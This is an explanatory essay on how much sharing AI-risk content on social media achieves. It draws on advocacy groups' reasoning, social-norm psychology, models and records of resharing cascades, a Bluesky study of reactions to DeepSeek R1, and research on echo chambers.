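# Sharing AI risk content on social media as an individual contribution

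## What sharing is supposed to achieve

Sharing content about AI risk on social media is a common form of individual advocacy among people who fear a catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence. A *share* is any act by which an ordinary user passes content on, such as writing a public post, reposting someone else's, commenting under a news story with a link, or sending the link to a friend or a family group chat. People share newspaper articles, explainer videos, recorded talks, petitions and memes. "AI risk" means the danger that AI systems more capable than humans cause a disaster on the scale of human extinction, as opposed to nearer harms such as biased software. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, published a one-sentence statement, widely endorsed by senior researchers, on making this danger a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Machine Intelligence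 Research Institute (MIRI) quotes that statement and goes further. Its researchers expect "an unprecedented catastrophe" if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI this decade.

Campaign groups ask their supporters to share. PauseAI's *Take action* lists posting about AI risk and making articles, videos or memes, alongside emailing politicians, protesting and signing petitions. ControlAI, which wants a ban on superintelligence, gives informing everyone, including friends and family, as the first step in *How You Can Help*. MIRI's *Take Action* states the political reasoning most plainly: leaders respond to their constituents, so the more the public demands a sane AI policy, the more likely policymakers are to work on one. MIRI grants that awareness "can't save the world on its own" and treats it as a precursor to policy. Because sharing is a means to an end, a fair test of it has to consider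 more than likes.

### The advocates' case

Holden Karnofsky (2023) argued in *Spreading messages to help with the most important century* that practically everyone can help at least a little by talking to friends, writing explanations for people they know well, or posting on Facebook and Twitter. He anticipated the charge of slacktivism (easy public support that replaces more demanding help), but guessed that the effect could still be large. Very few people understood the important ideas about AI, so a bit more awareness might snowball. He also argued that many people find the subject too weird to bring up, and that when credible people discuss it reasonably, others start to feel that it is all right to take it seriously.

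Karnofsky was selective about which messages to spread. Suppose you tell a friend that AI could soon be enormously powerful and that building it in haste would be dangerous. The first idea is easier to grasp, so the friend might accept only that one and help a favoured country or company build it first. Karnofsky wrote that he had seen this happen in several significant cases, which he did not describe, and that he worried about it most among people in and around governments. If he is right, some shares do harm, and counting the people persuaded won't reveal it without also recording what they came to believe.

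The messages he did want people to spread are harder to fit into a meme. They include that an AI with dangerous aims of its own threatens everybody, including whoever builds it, that a system can look safe in tests because it has learned to look safe, and that companies should have to demonstrate safety before they deploy. He wanted listeners to be able to hold a reasonable position in a detailed back-and-forth, and he expected hearing from the same person often to help more with that than "some viral blast of memery."

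*Mode 6*, an outreach playbook for people who want to act alone, ranks ways of sharing on a similar basis. It labels two as "high-signal": a direct message with a brief personal note, and a comment on a relevant post with a link and one sentence of framing. It labels mass-posting without context and arguing in comment threads "low-signal". It also provides a 60-second script for conversations. The speaker first asks who is responsible when an AI system makes a bad call, explains that laws and oversight have not kept up, then stops, and offers a link if the other person seems interested. If the other person is sceptical, the speaker lets it go.

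The playbook gives no measurements to support its ranking. Its script also steers away from extinction and towards a gap in oversight, which fits poorly with Karnofsky's warning against using the version of each idea that is easiest to agree with. While the playbook favours private messages, MIRI tells supporters to prioritise communication that scales, since a podcast with hundreds of listeners may be a better use of time than a one-to-one conversation.

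### Two claims in one

Karnofsky's two reasons are separate claims, though advocates usually treat them as one. The *information claim* is that people learn something new from a share. PauseAI relies on it when it tells readers that the group of people aware of AI risks is still small. The *norm claim* is that a share shows people that others like them take the risk seriously. ControlAI's *Ways to take action* relies on this claim when it suggests that a public commitment can "signal the breadth of concern about AI safety."

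A shared post can inform someone about AI risk without showing her what her own circle thinks, or the reverse. If she has already seen the warning many times, she learns nothing new about the risk when her brother-in-law posts it, but she may be surprised that he did. A link from a stranger can contain plenty of news without being evidence of her circle's views. The bare warning is also less likely to be news than it was in January 2023, now that some posts about AI risk have had more than 100 million views. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports 169 million for one researcher's resignation thread. The reasoning behind the warning may still be new to most people.

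The norm claim rests on the social psychology concept of a *perceived norm*, which is what a person believes others do, think or approve of, whether or not the belief is right. McDonald and Crandall (2015) describe the usual distinction between descriptive norms, which are what people in a group do, and injunctive norms, which are what they approve of. *Social change via social norms* (Prentice and Paluck, 2020) gives the example of a hotel guest wondering whether people reuse their towels. The guest notices whether a roommate hangs a towel up, sees how many used towels are on the housekeeping cart, perhaps asks a colleague, and revises the guess each time. On this view, a norm is a hypothesis that people keep testing against what they see, and a friend's post about AI is one more observation.

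A shared post is only a small signal of what the norm is, and people have other signals to go on. *Norm Perception as a Vehicle for Social Change* (2016), a research review, identifies three sources from which people work out a norm: the behaviour of individuals, summary information about a group, and signals from institutions. A share belongs to the first. An opinion poll is an example of the second and a new law of the third, and either might outweigh many posts. The review also notes that people's perceptions rarely match how others actually behave, so if people underestimate how many others worry about AI, visible worry can correct them. Advocates take hope from climate research on such misjudgements. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026) draws on a long line of this work, but some of it finds that people overestimate public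 engagement as well as underestimate it, and where they overestimate it, a share has no underestimate to correct.

The sharer's manner may also matter. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), Nate Soares argues that listeners pick up social cues, so they tend to dismiss a worry the speaker seems ashamed of and take it more seriously when the speaker treats it as an obvious, serious threat. His evidence is anecdotes and early readers' praise for a forthcoming book. Of seven national security professionals approached, five praised it strongly, one praised it with qualifications, and one said they lacked time. He concedes that the evidence is filtered in some ways. It also concerns prominent people reading a whole book, which is very different from an acquaintance scrolling past a repost.

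*Homophily*, the tendency of people to be connected to others who resemble them, is a problem for both claims. A keen runner who announces a local race to her friends will mostly be telling other runners. *Birds of a Feather* (McPherson, Smith-Lovin and Cook, 2001) reviewed decades of research and found homophily in marriage, friendship, work and acquaintance. In one national American sample, among adults who named two or more people with whom they discussed important matters, only 8% named anyone of another race. The review also found similarity in values and beliefs, and concluded that information flowing through networks tends to stay local as a result.

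Friends tend to resemble each other. This weakens the claim that sharing informs people, because the friends of someone worried about AI are more likely than strangers to have already heard the information. It has a mixed effect on the claim that sharing changes perceived norms. A sharer who resembles the viewer is a better guide to what "people like me" think, but the viewer may already hold the same view.

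### The chain from screen to action

Several things have to happen before sharing a post has any effect on the world. For the information claim, the link has to appear on a friend's screen, and the friend has to notice it, open it, believe it and act on it. For the norm claim, the friend has to notice the post, take it as a sign of what others think, and act on that. This second sequence is shorter because the friend doesn't have to open the link, and seeing a familiar name beside a headline may be enough. However, a single sighting probably shifts a person's estimate of the norm only slightly.

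*Reach* is the number of different people at the start of the chain who are shown the content. If forty people live in a building and all pass a notice in the stairwell, its reach is forty, however often each of them passes it. Views are more like the total number of times they pass it.

Communication researchers have drawn up chains like this for decades. The psychologist William McGuire identified twelve steps, from exposure to the point where a new position becomes part of a person's sense of self, and each depends on success at all the earlier ones. The Communication Initiative's *Information-Processing Paradigm* compares a campaign on this model to a chain no stronger than its weakest link. *Message to desired action* (Therkelsen and Fiebich, 2001) lists six steps: reach, attention, understanding, belief, recall and action. Recall is easy to overlook, but someone who finds a video convincing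 in March has to remember it when a candidate asks for her vote in the autumn.

Planners use the model to keep their expectations modest. *The VERB™ Campaign Logic Model* (Huhman, Heitzler and Wong, 2004) describes a campaign by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention to get children aged nine to thirteen to be physically active. The campaign aimed to change both the children's beliefs about exercise and their sense of whether people important to them approved of it. The planners reasoned that a campaign needs very high exposure to have a measurable effect on the population, because some of the audience drops out at every stage. VERB used television, billboards and school events to seek that exposure. The planners also expected some children to skip the stage of forming an intention and go straight to being active.

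If the links work in sequence, the contribution of one share is roughly a product:

people who act = people reached × fraction who notice × fraction of those who open × fraction of those who believe × fraction of those who act

In an invented example, a post reaches 200 people, half notice it, a tenth of those open it, a fifth of those come to believe something new, and one in twenty of those acts. That gives 200 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.1, or one action for every ten posts. Even if all 200 noticed, opened and believed the post, only ten would act. Getting everyone to notice could at most double the number of actions, whereas raising the fraction of believers who act could increase it up to twentyfold.

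The estimate is rough because the steps are not independent. The friends most likely to open a link about AI risk are often the ones who already agree, so the average rate of opening overstates the post's effect on everyone else. An estimate of how many minds a share changed should start from the people who did not already agree, who are fewer and less likely to open the link.

The arithmetic also helps explain why the playbook and MIRI disagree. On the figures above, one public post gets ten people to open the link. If half of all friends open a link that comes with a personal note, the sender would have to write twenty notes to match that. The notes may do more after the link is opened, since a friend can ask questions and the sender can answer them. A private note does less to support the norm claim, because only one person sees it. Which approach works better depends on rates that neither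 the playbook nor MIRI gives.

The last link depends heavily on *response efficacy*, a person's belief that a recommended action would reduce the threat. Someone who doubts that a smoke alarm would wake them in time will not buy one, however much they fear a fire. Self-efficacy is the separate belief that one can carry out the action, such as installing the alarm. *Lessons learned from the “Goodie Box”*, a study of messages about cervical cancer prevention, uses both ideas as parts of the extended parallel process model, a theory of how people respond to frightening messages. According to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, the theory predicts that people who see a threat will accept the message if they also see an effective remedy, and will otherwise protect themselves by rejecting it.

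AI risk looks like a hard case for that theory. The threat is enormous, and the remedy offered to an ordinary reader is usually to email a politician. PauseAI seems aware of the problem, since it tells newcomers that their actions matter more than they think. *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, a November 2025 paper, finds little strong evidence of greater public interest in regulating AI after years of prominent warnings from authority figures, and contends that engaging people directly on extinction may not even be a viable strategy. This is real evidence against the final link, but it concerns headlines and famous names, and a warning from a friend could work better or worse.

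### What the evidence can test

Researchers mostly measure only one or two of the steps between a share and its intended effect. Platform records of reposts can show how many people a share reaches. Data on networks and on the software that ranks posts can show who those people are and whether they were likely to agree beforehand. Neither can show whether anyone believed the post. View counts for AI risk posts are more relevant to this subject but have the same limit.

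Experiments that alter people's real feeds come closer to testing the steps from exposure to opinion under ordinary conditions, but they usually change far more than one friend's post. The useful experiments for the norm claim vary what people see or hear of others' views, then measure what they believe and do. Studies of fatigue are relevant to whether people notice and open a post, particularly when they have already seen many on the same subject. The effect of posting on the person who posts is not one of these steps and needs separate studies.

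Tests of persuasion need the most careful reading. A researcher who pays people to read an article about AI risk and then asks for their opinions measures belief only among readers, since everyone in the study has to see, notice and open the article. *Improving Health Literacy Responsiveness*, a study of brochures in doctors' waiting rooms, calls this "forced exposure" and points out that people pay attention because of the research setting, and often not because of the material. Even when researchers left health leaflets within reach at the counters of twelve British pharmacies, customers took only 50% to 72% of them. Estimating the effect of sharing an article therefore requires multiplying the result from paid readers by the chance that a friend scrolling through a feed will stop to read it.

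## How far one share travels: models and records of cascades

A post on social media spreads in rounds. The sharer's contacts see it first, a few of them may pass it on, and the people they reach may do the same. A *cascade* is the tree of reshares that starts from one post. How many people it reaches depends on the size of the first audience and on whether each later round is larger or smaller than the one before.

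### The arithmetic of resharing

Let V be the number of people who see the original post. If each viewer reshares it with probability p, and each reshare reaches m people who had not yet seen it, then each viewer adds an average of p × m new viewers. This average is called the *reproduction number*, or R, after the term in epidemiology for the average number of people one patient infects.

R = p × m

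The second round then has V × R viewers, the third has V × R², and so on. If R is below 1, the rounds shrink and their sum settles at a finite total:

expected viewers = V + VR + VR² + … = V / (1 − R)

In an invented example, a woman with 400 contacts posts a video about AI risk and 15% of them see it, so V is 60. Each viewer has a 0.5% chance of resharing, and each reshare reaches 60 new people. R is then 0.005 × 60 = 0.3, and the expected total is 60 / 0.7, or about 86 viewers, about 26 of them from resharing.

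Usually, though, resharing would add no viewers. The chance that none of her 60 viewers reshares is 0.995 to the 60th power, or 74%. The other 26% of such posts would reach about 160 viewers on average.

A small change in R affects the total much more when R is close to 1 than when it is low. If her viewers were twice as likely to reshare, R would be 0.6 and the total would be 150. At an R of 0.9, the total would be 600. The formula no longer works when R is 1 or above, because each round is then at least as large as the last until the post runs out of new people to reach.

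Overlapping friendships lower R, since m counts only new viewers. Centola and Macy (2007) give the standard illustration in *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties*. If Adam is close to Betty and Betty is close to Charlie, Adam and Charlie are probably close too, so the others have often already heard what one of them passes on. If half of the 60 people who see each reshare had already seen the woman's video, m would fall to 30, R to 0.15 and the total to about 71.

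In real networks, people's contacts can overlap a lot. Huynh, Tian and Rodríguez (2026), in *Group Dynamics of Engagement with AI Topics on Bluesky*, mapped who follows whom in 17 communities on Bluesky, a platform similar to Twitter. They found average clustering, or how often two of a person's connections are also connected to each other, between 0.45 and 0.75. Those communities had formed around shared interests, so someone whose contacts are a mix of relatives, colleagues and old school friends might have less overlap.

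The probability p also varies. *Paper Skygest* (2026), which describes a feed of academic papers on Bluesky, reports that the rate at which users liked or reposted a post depended strongly on its position in the feed, so p depends partly on the ranking software.

If the woman posted the same thing again, she might reach some of the 340 contacts who missed it the first time. *Attentional DoS* (2026), a study of repeat reposting on X, found that the gain from repeating grew with the number of people the reposter usually reached, but not with the number of repeats. A repeat mainly shows the post to the reposter's own audience again, so the size of that audience limits what it can add.

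### Most posts stop at the first audience

Researchers can rarely see who viewed a post, so they count the people who posted it. In the model, if every poster reaches the same number of new people, each one leads on average to R further posters, and the expected size of a cascade, including the person who started it, is 1 / (1 − R). When R is 0.3, the expected size is 1.43 people.

Bakshy, Hofman and colleagues (2011), in *Everyone's an Influencer*, used shortened web links to trace 74 million cascades that 1.6 million Twitter users started over two months in 2009. If one user posted a link and a follower later posted the same link, the researchers credited the first user with the second post. The average cascade contained 1.14 people and the median contained one, the person who started it. On the simple model, an average of 1.14 implies an R of about 0.12. Even that may be too high, because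 people who follow each other have similar interests and sometimes post the same link independently. But reposting is also a strict measure of influence, because it misses followers who read the link but didn't post it.

Cascades also tend to be small outside Twitter. In *The Structure of Online Diffusion Networks*, Goel, Watts and Goldstein (2012) compared seven kinds of online spread, including Twitter news stories, a Facebook application about friends' political views, an online game and a paid telephone service. Across the seven, between 73% and 95% of cascades consisted of one person, and average size ranged from 1.1 to 1.4 people.

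Goel, Watts and Goldstein looked for rare, very large online cascades that would make up for all the failures, and did not find them. Bird flu may have spread in that way. It has probably jumped to humans many times and infected only a handful of people nearly every time, yet most of the people who ever caught it may have done so in the 1918 pandemic. In all seven online cases, cascades of more than ten people accounted for less than 10% of adoptions (their word for posting the link, playing the game or buying the service). Between 94% and 99% of adopters had either started independently or were one step from someone who had.

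Large cascades exist, but studying them takes an enormous sample. Goel, Anderson and colleagues (2016), in *The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion*, collected about a billion cascades from Twitter, covering news stories, videos, pictures and petitions. The average cascade had 1.3 posters, and about one in 4,000 reached 100. With a distribution like this, the average can mislead. If 999 posts reach 60 people each and one reaches a million, the average is about 1,060 viewers, which is far from the audience of any single post.

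Goel, Anderson and colleagues also measured each large cascade's *structural virality*, the average number of steps between two people in the tree of reposts. When everyone reposts from one famous account, any two reposters are two steps apart, so the score is about 2. Long chains of friends passing a post to friends score much higher. Unexpectedly, pictures and videos with 10,000 or more reposts had a median score below 3, so even these large cascades owed most of their size to one or a few large broadcasts.

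Petitions were different, with a median between 7 and 8, equivalent to a branching tree three or four generations deep. The researchers suspected that few big accounts broadcast petitions. AI campaigners ask supporters to circulate petitions, and this finding suggests that ordinary people matter more to a successful petition than to a successful video, though it doesn't make any given petition more likely to succeed.

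The same team tested the simple model on simulated networks of 25 million people. When everyone had roughly the same number of followers and every post was equally infectious, cascade sizes clustered tightly around the average, unlike those of real cascades. The fit improved greatly once follower counts could range from ten to a million. The best match had an R of about 0.5. (The simple formula gives about 0.23 for an average cascade of 1.3, but both figures are well below 1.) In such a network, nearly every post stops spreading quickly, but very occasionally someone with an enormous following reshares one. The formula V / (1 − R) therefore predicts the reach of an ordinary post reasonably well but that of a hit poorly, because a hit depends on exactly who reshares it.

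These records date from 2004 to 2012, and platforms have changed since then, especially in how they choose what to show users. Later evidence on the shape of cascades is similar. *A Survey of Information Cascade Analysis* (2020) found that on Weibo, a Chinese platform, cascades of fewer than 3,000 reposts had a median structural virality of about 2 to 2.3, close to a pure broadcast. *Impact of individual actions on the collective response of social systems* (2026) models responses on Twitter by counting only a poster's direct followers and representing everyone further away with a single fitted probability. This model agrees well with the data.

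### Can an ordinary user start a large cascade?

Bakshy and colleagues tried to predict which users would start large cascades. The useful predictors were a user's number of followers and how often those followers had reposted the user's links before. Users in the most promising group had more than about 1,870 followers and had averaged 6.2 reposts from direct followers. The model predicted about 8.7 additional posts per link for this group, which is still a small number but far more than most people get.

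The model accounted for 98% of the variation in average influence across groups of similar users, but its predictions for individuals were unreliable. It accounted for 34% of the variation across individual users, because most people with a large following and a good record did not start large cascades either.

The researchers paid people to rate a sample of links. Links that raters found interesting or that gave them positive feelings spread further on average, but adding the ratings to the model didn't improve its predictions. People who explain why something went viral usually look only at the successes and overlook the many interesting links that hardly spread. Someone who chooses an AI video carefully may improve the odds a little, but won't be able to tell in advance whether it will spread widely.

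The title *Everyone's an Influencer* is more encouraging than the paper's results. It rests on a calculation of how much influence a marketer gets per dollar. If the only cost is paying each user one cent per follower for a post, the least influential users, with about 14 followers each, deliver over fifteen times as much influence per dollar as the most influential. If finding and signing up each user costs $1,000, the most influential users are the better buy. The researchers described these conclusions as hypotheses that still needed to be tested in experiments.

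The calculation gives campaigns a reason to recruit many ordinary supporters. An organisation that persuades ten thousand people to post can rely on the average result, and perhaps on a few posts that happen to spread widely, but each of those people should expect the median result, which is no reposts.

How far a post travels may depend more on the people around the sharer than on the sharer. Watts and Dodds (2007), in *Influentials, Networks, and Public Opinion Formation*, ran computer simulations of people influencing one another. Under most of the conditions they tried, a critical mass of easily influenced people, rather than exceptionally influential individuals, drove large cascades. If opinion about AI risk spreads the same way, a post travels far when many people are already close to taking the subject seriously, and the same post from the same person would not have spread a few years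 earlier.

### Private shares and unread links

Public records miss whatever people send in private messages and closed groups. Rutgers' *Beyond the Public Feed* describes one link with about 2,800 public interactions on Facebook and about 109,000 private ones, more than 97% of the total. The research behind it, *Private Sharing of Public Content on Social Networks*, found that people share a significant portion of prominent news content privately. Most cascade studies would therefore not record a supporter sending a link to the family group chat.

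Heavy private sharing needn't mean long private chains, since thousands of people may each forward an article to one friend. Goel, Watts and Goldstein examined seven cases, including a charity website that Yahoo ran in 2010. The site gave every visitor a personal link, so Yahoo could trace recruitment through email and instant messages as well as public posts. Even so, 89% of cascades contained only one person, and the average size was 1.2. Visitors counted only if they also posted a description of a kind act they had done, which takes more effort than forwarding a link, so the result is only suggestive evidence that private chains are short.

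People also share links they haven't opened. Sundar, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Sharing without clicking on news in social media*, analysed more than 35 million public Facebook posts containing links from 2017 to 2020. In about 75% of shares, the person had not clicked on the link. This was more common with politically extreme content and content that matched the sharer's own politics, and partisans did it more than neutral users.

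The figure comes from links that had already been widely shared. Penn State, where Sundar works, describes them as links that Americans had shared more than 100 times. *What are the odds Facebook users read the news articles*, from NJIT, the university of second author Eugene Cho Snyder, adds that the team analysed links with over 2,395 shares, for which the noise Facebook had added to protect privacy mattered less. Snyder also acknowledged that some people may have read an item in some other way before sharing it. People who share an obscure essay about AI might be more careful than those who share a popular news story.

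The finding weakens the claim that sharing informs people. People who reshare without reading can keep a cascade going, but they reliably pass on only the headline and blurb. "Scientists warn AI could end humanity" can be conveyed that way, but most of Karnofsky's preferred messages can't, such as that an AI system can look safe in tests because it has learned to look safe. The finding is less of a problem for the claim that sharing changes perceived norms, because a viewer can notice that a friend has posted a warning whether or not the friend read the article.

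People also read without sharing. infoDOCKET's *New Study Highlights Power of Crowd to Transmit News on Twitter* (2016) describes research in which people shared over 90% of the links within a few hours, while 70% of the clicks came after the first hour and 18% came in the second week. Arnaud Legout, one of the researchers, concluded that sharing and reading were "poorly correlated". So a post with no reshares may still have readers, some of them days later, and a sharer who checks the repost count the same evening will learn little about them.

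### When one friend is not enough

In the simple model, a person may pass a post on after seeing it once. Centola and Macy call this *simple contagion*, and their examples include a cold and a football score. After one person tells you who won, you don't need a second to confirm it before you tell others. In a *complex contagion*, a person adopts an idea or behaviour only after contact with at least two others who have adopted it.

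Spread in a complex contagion depends on how many different people someone is exposed to, so ten posts from one friend count as a single source. In a simple contagion, repeated exposure to the same person also raises the chance of transmission. If each exposure has a probability P of transmission, the chance after E exposures is 1 − (1 − P)^E. When P is 2%, ten exposures raise the chance to about 18%, even if all ten come from the same friend.

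Centola and Macy offer four reasons why people might hold out for more than one source:

- Some actions, such as joining a strike, are worth more or cost less once others have joined.
- A surprising story is more credible from several people, since one might have made it up.
- Behaviour that looks deviant in one person can look legitimate when several friends do it.
- Excitement and anger build up when people share them in a group.

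Credibility and legitimacy both seem relevant to AI risk. News that a researcher has resigned from an AI company can spread the way a football score does. But the belief that AI might kill everyone is surprising, and Karnofsky thought many people found it too weird to bring up, so hearing it from a second and third friend could well matter. This is an argument by analogy, and none of this research tested it on AI.

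The distinction changes which friendships are useful. A *long tie* connects two people who have no friends in common. It spreads news well because what one person shares is usually new to the other. But it gives each person only one source, and a complex contagion needs what Centola and Macy call a wide bridge, meaning several ties between the same two groups. According to *Complex contagions* (2022), a later overview, these bridges usually consist of strong ties because close friends tend to have friends in common.

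In *The Spread of Behavior in an Online Social Network Experiment*, Centola (2010) tested the idea by recruiting 1,528 people from health websites and giving each of them six or eight anonymous "health buddies". In some networks, a person's buddies were also buddies with each other. In the others, he rewired the ties at random, which removed most of this overlap but left everyone with the same number of buddies. One person in each network then sent the first invitations to join a health forum, and whenever anyone joined, their buddies received an email about it.

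The forum spread further in the clustered networks, reaching 54% of people on average compared with 38% in the random ones, and it spread more than four times as fast. People were significantly more likely to join after a second invitation than after one. A third invitation had a smaller effect, and further ones had no significant effect, perhaps because few people received that many. Since Centola assigned people to networks at random, friendships between similar people can't explain the result. But the experiment tested an uncontroversial decision by people already interested in health, who learned of the forum by email from strangers.

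*Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (2018) challenges this theory. It points out that the case for clustering rests on models in which people never adopt before a fixed number of their contacts have. When the threshold is noisy, so that people sometimes adopt before reaching it, long ties speed up the spread. Some people surely change their minds about AI after hearing from one person, so the advantage of clustering is less secure for AI risk than Centola's experiment alone would suggest.

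In the worked example, 30 of the 60 people reached by each reshare had already seen the woman's video because their friendships overlapped. They add nothing to reach, but if complex contagion does apply, they may be the people most likely to change their minds, because they have now seen two friends post it.

This makes the effect of a single share harder to judge. The first person in a circle to post about AI risk may persuade nobody, but that post makes a colleague's post a month later the second instead of the first. Counting the minds changed in the week after a share would miss this effect. Because of homophily, circles where several people already post about AI risk mostly agree about it. A second or third voice is probably most useful in a circle where one or two people have raised the subject and most have not made up their minds.

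### Outside news and talk between users

When many people post about the same subject at once, they may be influencing each other or reacting separately to the same news. Huynh and colleagues tried to distinguish the two by studying how their 17 Bluesky communities reacted to DeepSeek R1, a language model that a Chinese company released on 20 January 2025. Public attention peaked a week later, when DeepSeek's app overtook ChatGPT at the top of Apple's US App Store and the chip maker Nvidia lost about $590 billion in market value.

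The researchers found the communities through starter packs, which are lists of accounts that Bluesky users recommend to each other. Six communities had something to do with AI and eleven were academic disciplines. A user counted as engaged for a day after any post containing "deepseek" or "deep seek". To estimate the pull of outside news, the researchers looked at users who followed nobody currently engaged and measured how often they started posting on the day of peak attention. They compared this with an estimate for a quiet period. They then fitted the rate at which engagement spread along follow links to the remaining activity, and calculated a reproduction number:

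R = (β / γ) × λ

Here β is the rate at which an engaged account draws in a follower, γ is the rate at which people stop posting on the subject, and λ measures how strongly the pattern of follow links amplifies whatever passes through it. Eleven communities had enough repeat posting for a reliable estimate, and their peak values of R ran from 0.74 to 1.81. Six of them show how little R had to do with the strength of the outside push:

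| Community | Users who engaged | Outside push, compared with a quiet period | Peak R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-AI activists | 19.8% | 112 times | 1.81 |
| Computer science | 9.7% | 78 times | 1.46 |
| AI research | 10.7% | 19 times | 1.37 |
| Anti-AI activists | 16.0% | 110 times | 1.08 |
| Economics | 5.1% | 342 times | 1.03 |
| Genetics and biotechnology | 2.0% | 76 times | 0.74 |

The two activist groups are the easiest to compare because the news hit both about equally hard. Discussion among the pro-AI activists kept growing and peaked 2.9 days after the day of peak attention, while discussion among the anti-AI activists peaked after 1.4 days and faded sooner. In the model, the difference comes about equally from the pro-AI group's network amplifying more and from its higher rate of spread relative to the rate at which people dropped out.

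Values above 1 are compatible with the far lower R in the Twitter records because the two measure different things. The Twitter studies followed one link from person to person. Huynh and colleagues counted any post that mentioned DeepSeek, in tightly connected communities, around the time each community was discussing it most. A subject can spread for a few days while hardly any individual post about it does. An R above 1 for the subject therefore gives a single sharer no reason to expect a growing cascade, though it does suggest that friends' posts can help keep a conversation going once the news has started it.

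The estimates are also rough. Starter packs favour prominent, well-followed accounts. The paper gives no margins of error, so it is unclear whether the R of 1.08 for the anti-AI activists is really above 1. The model treats people who return to the subject as new participants, so it overestimated the number of participants in one community by a factor of 2.4 and may have inflated R. It also counts some reactions to the release, made before the day of peak attention, as spread between users.

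For AI risk, the study's largest limitation is that it tracks talk about a model release. It counted any post that mentioned DeepSeek, whether the writer was worried about extinction, pleased about cheap software or upset about Nvidia shares, so the gap between the activist groups doesn't show that warnings about AI spread badly. A campaign message might spread very differently from news of a product launch. The study also applied its method to the engineering community's response to the "No Kings" political rally of 14 June 2025. There, the outside push was 210 times as strong as in a quiet period, almost all the engagement came within one day, and R quickly fell to 0.001.

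## Who sees a share: like-minded networks and feed ranking

A post can reach 60 people without reaching anyone whose mind it might change. The sharer's network may consist mostly of like-minded people (homophily), and *feed ranking*, the software that decides which posts each user sees and in what order, may not show the post to the others.

### How mixed people's networks are

*Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook* (Bakshy, Messing and Adamic, 2015) studied 10.1 million American users who stated their political leaning in their profiles. Over six months in 2014 and 2015, the researchers tracked 226,000 links to stories about politics, national news and world affairs, and scored each link by the average political leaning of the people who shared it. They called a story cross-cutting if it leaned towards the side opposite the viewer's.

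If liberals had received stories from random users, about 45% would have been cross-cutting, meaning aligned with the opposing side. Among the stories their friends shared, the figure was 24%, a drop of almost half. For conservatives, it fell from 40% to 35%, a drop of about an eighth.

Most people still had some friends with opposing political views. Conservatives made up 20% of the median liberal's friends who stated a leaning, and liberals made up 18% of the median conservative's. But for a quarter of liberals the share of conservatives was 9% or less, and for another quarter it was 36% or more.

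Bakshy and colleagues suggest that Facebook friendships are fairly mixed because they come from school, family and work, whereas people on Twitter and blogs tend to connect over a shared interest. Someone who joined X (formerly Twitter) to read about AI probably has followers who did the same, while her Facebook friends include cousins and former classmates. In *Exposure to Diverse Information on Facebook*, Bakshy, Adamic and Messing (2015) add that much of what people see and share comes from weak ties, the friends they interact with less often. When a sharer assumes that everyone she knows has already heard about AI risk, these are the contacts she is most likely to forget.

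The Facebook counts also give a rough idea of how often people see and click the links their friends share. Friends' shares created about 3.8 billion chances to see one of the stories. The link appeared on the viewer's screen in 903 million cases, and viewers clicked 59 million times. That is about 240 appearances and 16 clicks per 1,000 chances. Some people who didn't click will have read the headline and summary. An essay on AI risk might do worse, because these were popular stories, each shared by at least 20 people who had stated their politics. Facebook's feed has also changed since 2014.

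Other platforms look different. Cinelli, De Francisci Morales and colleagues (2021), in *The echo chamber effect on social media*, compared Facebook, Twitter, Reddit and Gab, a lightly moderated platform similar to Twitter. They gave each user a leaning on a topic, x, by averaging the scores of the items the user had posted or liked:

x = (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₐ) / a

Here a is the number of items and each c is an item's score, for example −1 for a pro-vaccine page and +1 for an anti-vaccine page. The researchers compared each user's leaning with the average leaning of their connections. The two were strongly correlated in conversations about abortion on Twitter and vaccines on Facebook. Reddit's politics forum formed a single left-leaning community, and Gab formed a single right-leaning one.

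The team then simulated a message starting from each user and spreading through these networks. On Facebook and Twitter, the people it reached leaned the same way as the sender. On Reddit and Gab, the audience's leaning didn't depend on the sender's, mostly because the users in each sample were so alike. The result therefore doesn't show that Reddit is a better place to reach people who disagree. In a forum where most users lean the same way, only a dissenter's message would reach mostly opponents.

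Facebook looks more divided in this study than in the 2015 one because the two teams mapped different networks. Cinelli and colleagues linked people who had commented on the same post from a page about vaccines, whether or not they knew each other. People who comment on such pages probably have stronger views than most. A supporter who posts an article in an AI safety group is sharing it with a network like the one Cinelli's team mapped, rather than the more mixed network of friends that Bakshy's team measured.

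Even on Twitter, the separation is incomplete. In *How Many People Live in Political Bubbles on Social Media?*, Eady, Nagler and colleagues (2019) linked survey answers to Twitter data and found no evidence of strict echo chambers, where people on opposite political sides have entirely separate news sources.

None of these correlations is evidence that posts persuade anyone. Friends may hold similar views because they influenced each other, or because they became friends after finding that they agreed. A snapshot of who is connected to whom can't distinguish between these explanations.

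### Does political likeness matter for AI risk?

The Facebook researchers measured political similarity. That is a good guide to who already agrees about AI risk only if concern about AI follows party lines, and opinions on some subjects don't.

Barberá, Jost and colleagues (2015), in *Tweeting from left to right*, examined nearly 150 million tweets on 12 subjects. They estimated the politics of 3.8 million users from the politicians, media outlets and interest groups they followed, then checked whether users passed on messages from the other side. People mostly exchanged information with those who shared their politics when the subject was the 2012 presidential election or the 2013 government shutdown, but they exchanged it across political lines much more freely when the subject was the Boston Marathon bombing or the Super Bowl.

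Whether a subject divides people politically can also change. After the 2012 shooting at an elementary school in Newtown, people across the political spectrum at first shared one another's messages. The exchange became more polarised as discussion turned to gun control, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Political Polarization on Twitter Depends on the Issue*.

Discussion of AI risk could follow the same pattern. "A researcher has resigned and says the technology is dangerous" reports an event, and people may share it whatever their politics. "Support this bill to restrain AI companies" requires them to take a side on regulation. If the comparison with Newtown holds, the first message will spread across party lines more easily than the second, and more easily now than after the parties have settled into opposing positions on AI. This is only an analogy, however, and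 the Twitter researchers tracked what people shared, not what they read.

Even if AI risk doesn't divide people by party, they could still sort into like-minded networks around it. People who comment on Facebook's vaccine pages form camps around vaccines, whatever their party. With AI, similar camps may form around profession and subculture. In the Bluesky study, members of the AI research community were more than five times as likely to post about DeepSeek as members of the genetics and biotechnology community. This is a difference in attention, and the difference in opinion may be smaller or larger. But it suggests that a machine learning engineer whose followers are evenly split between Democrats and Republicans could still be posting almost entirely to people who have already heard the argument.

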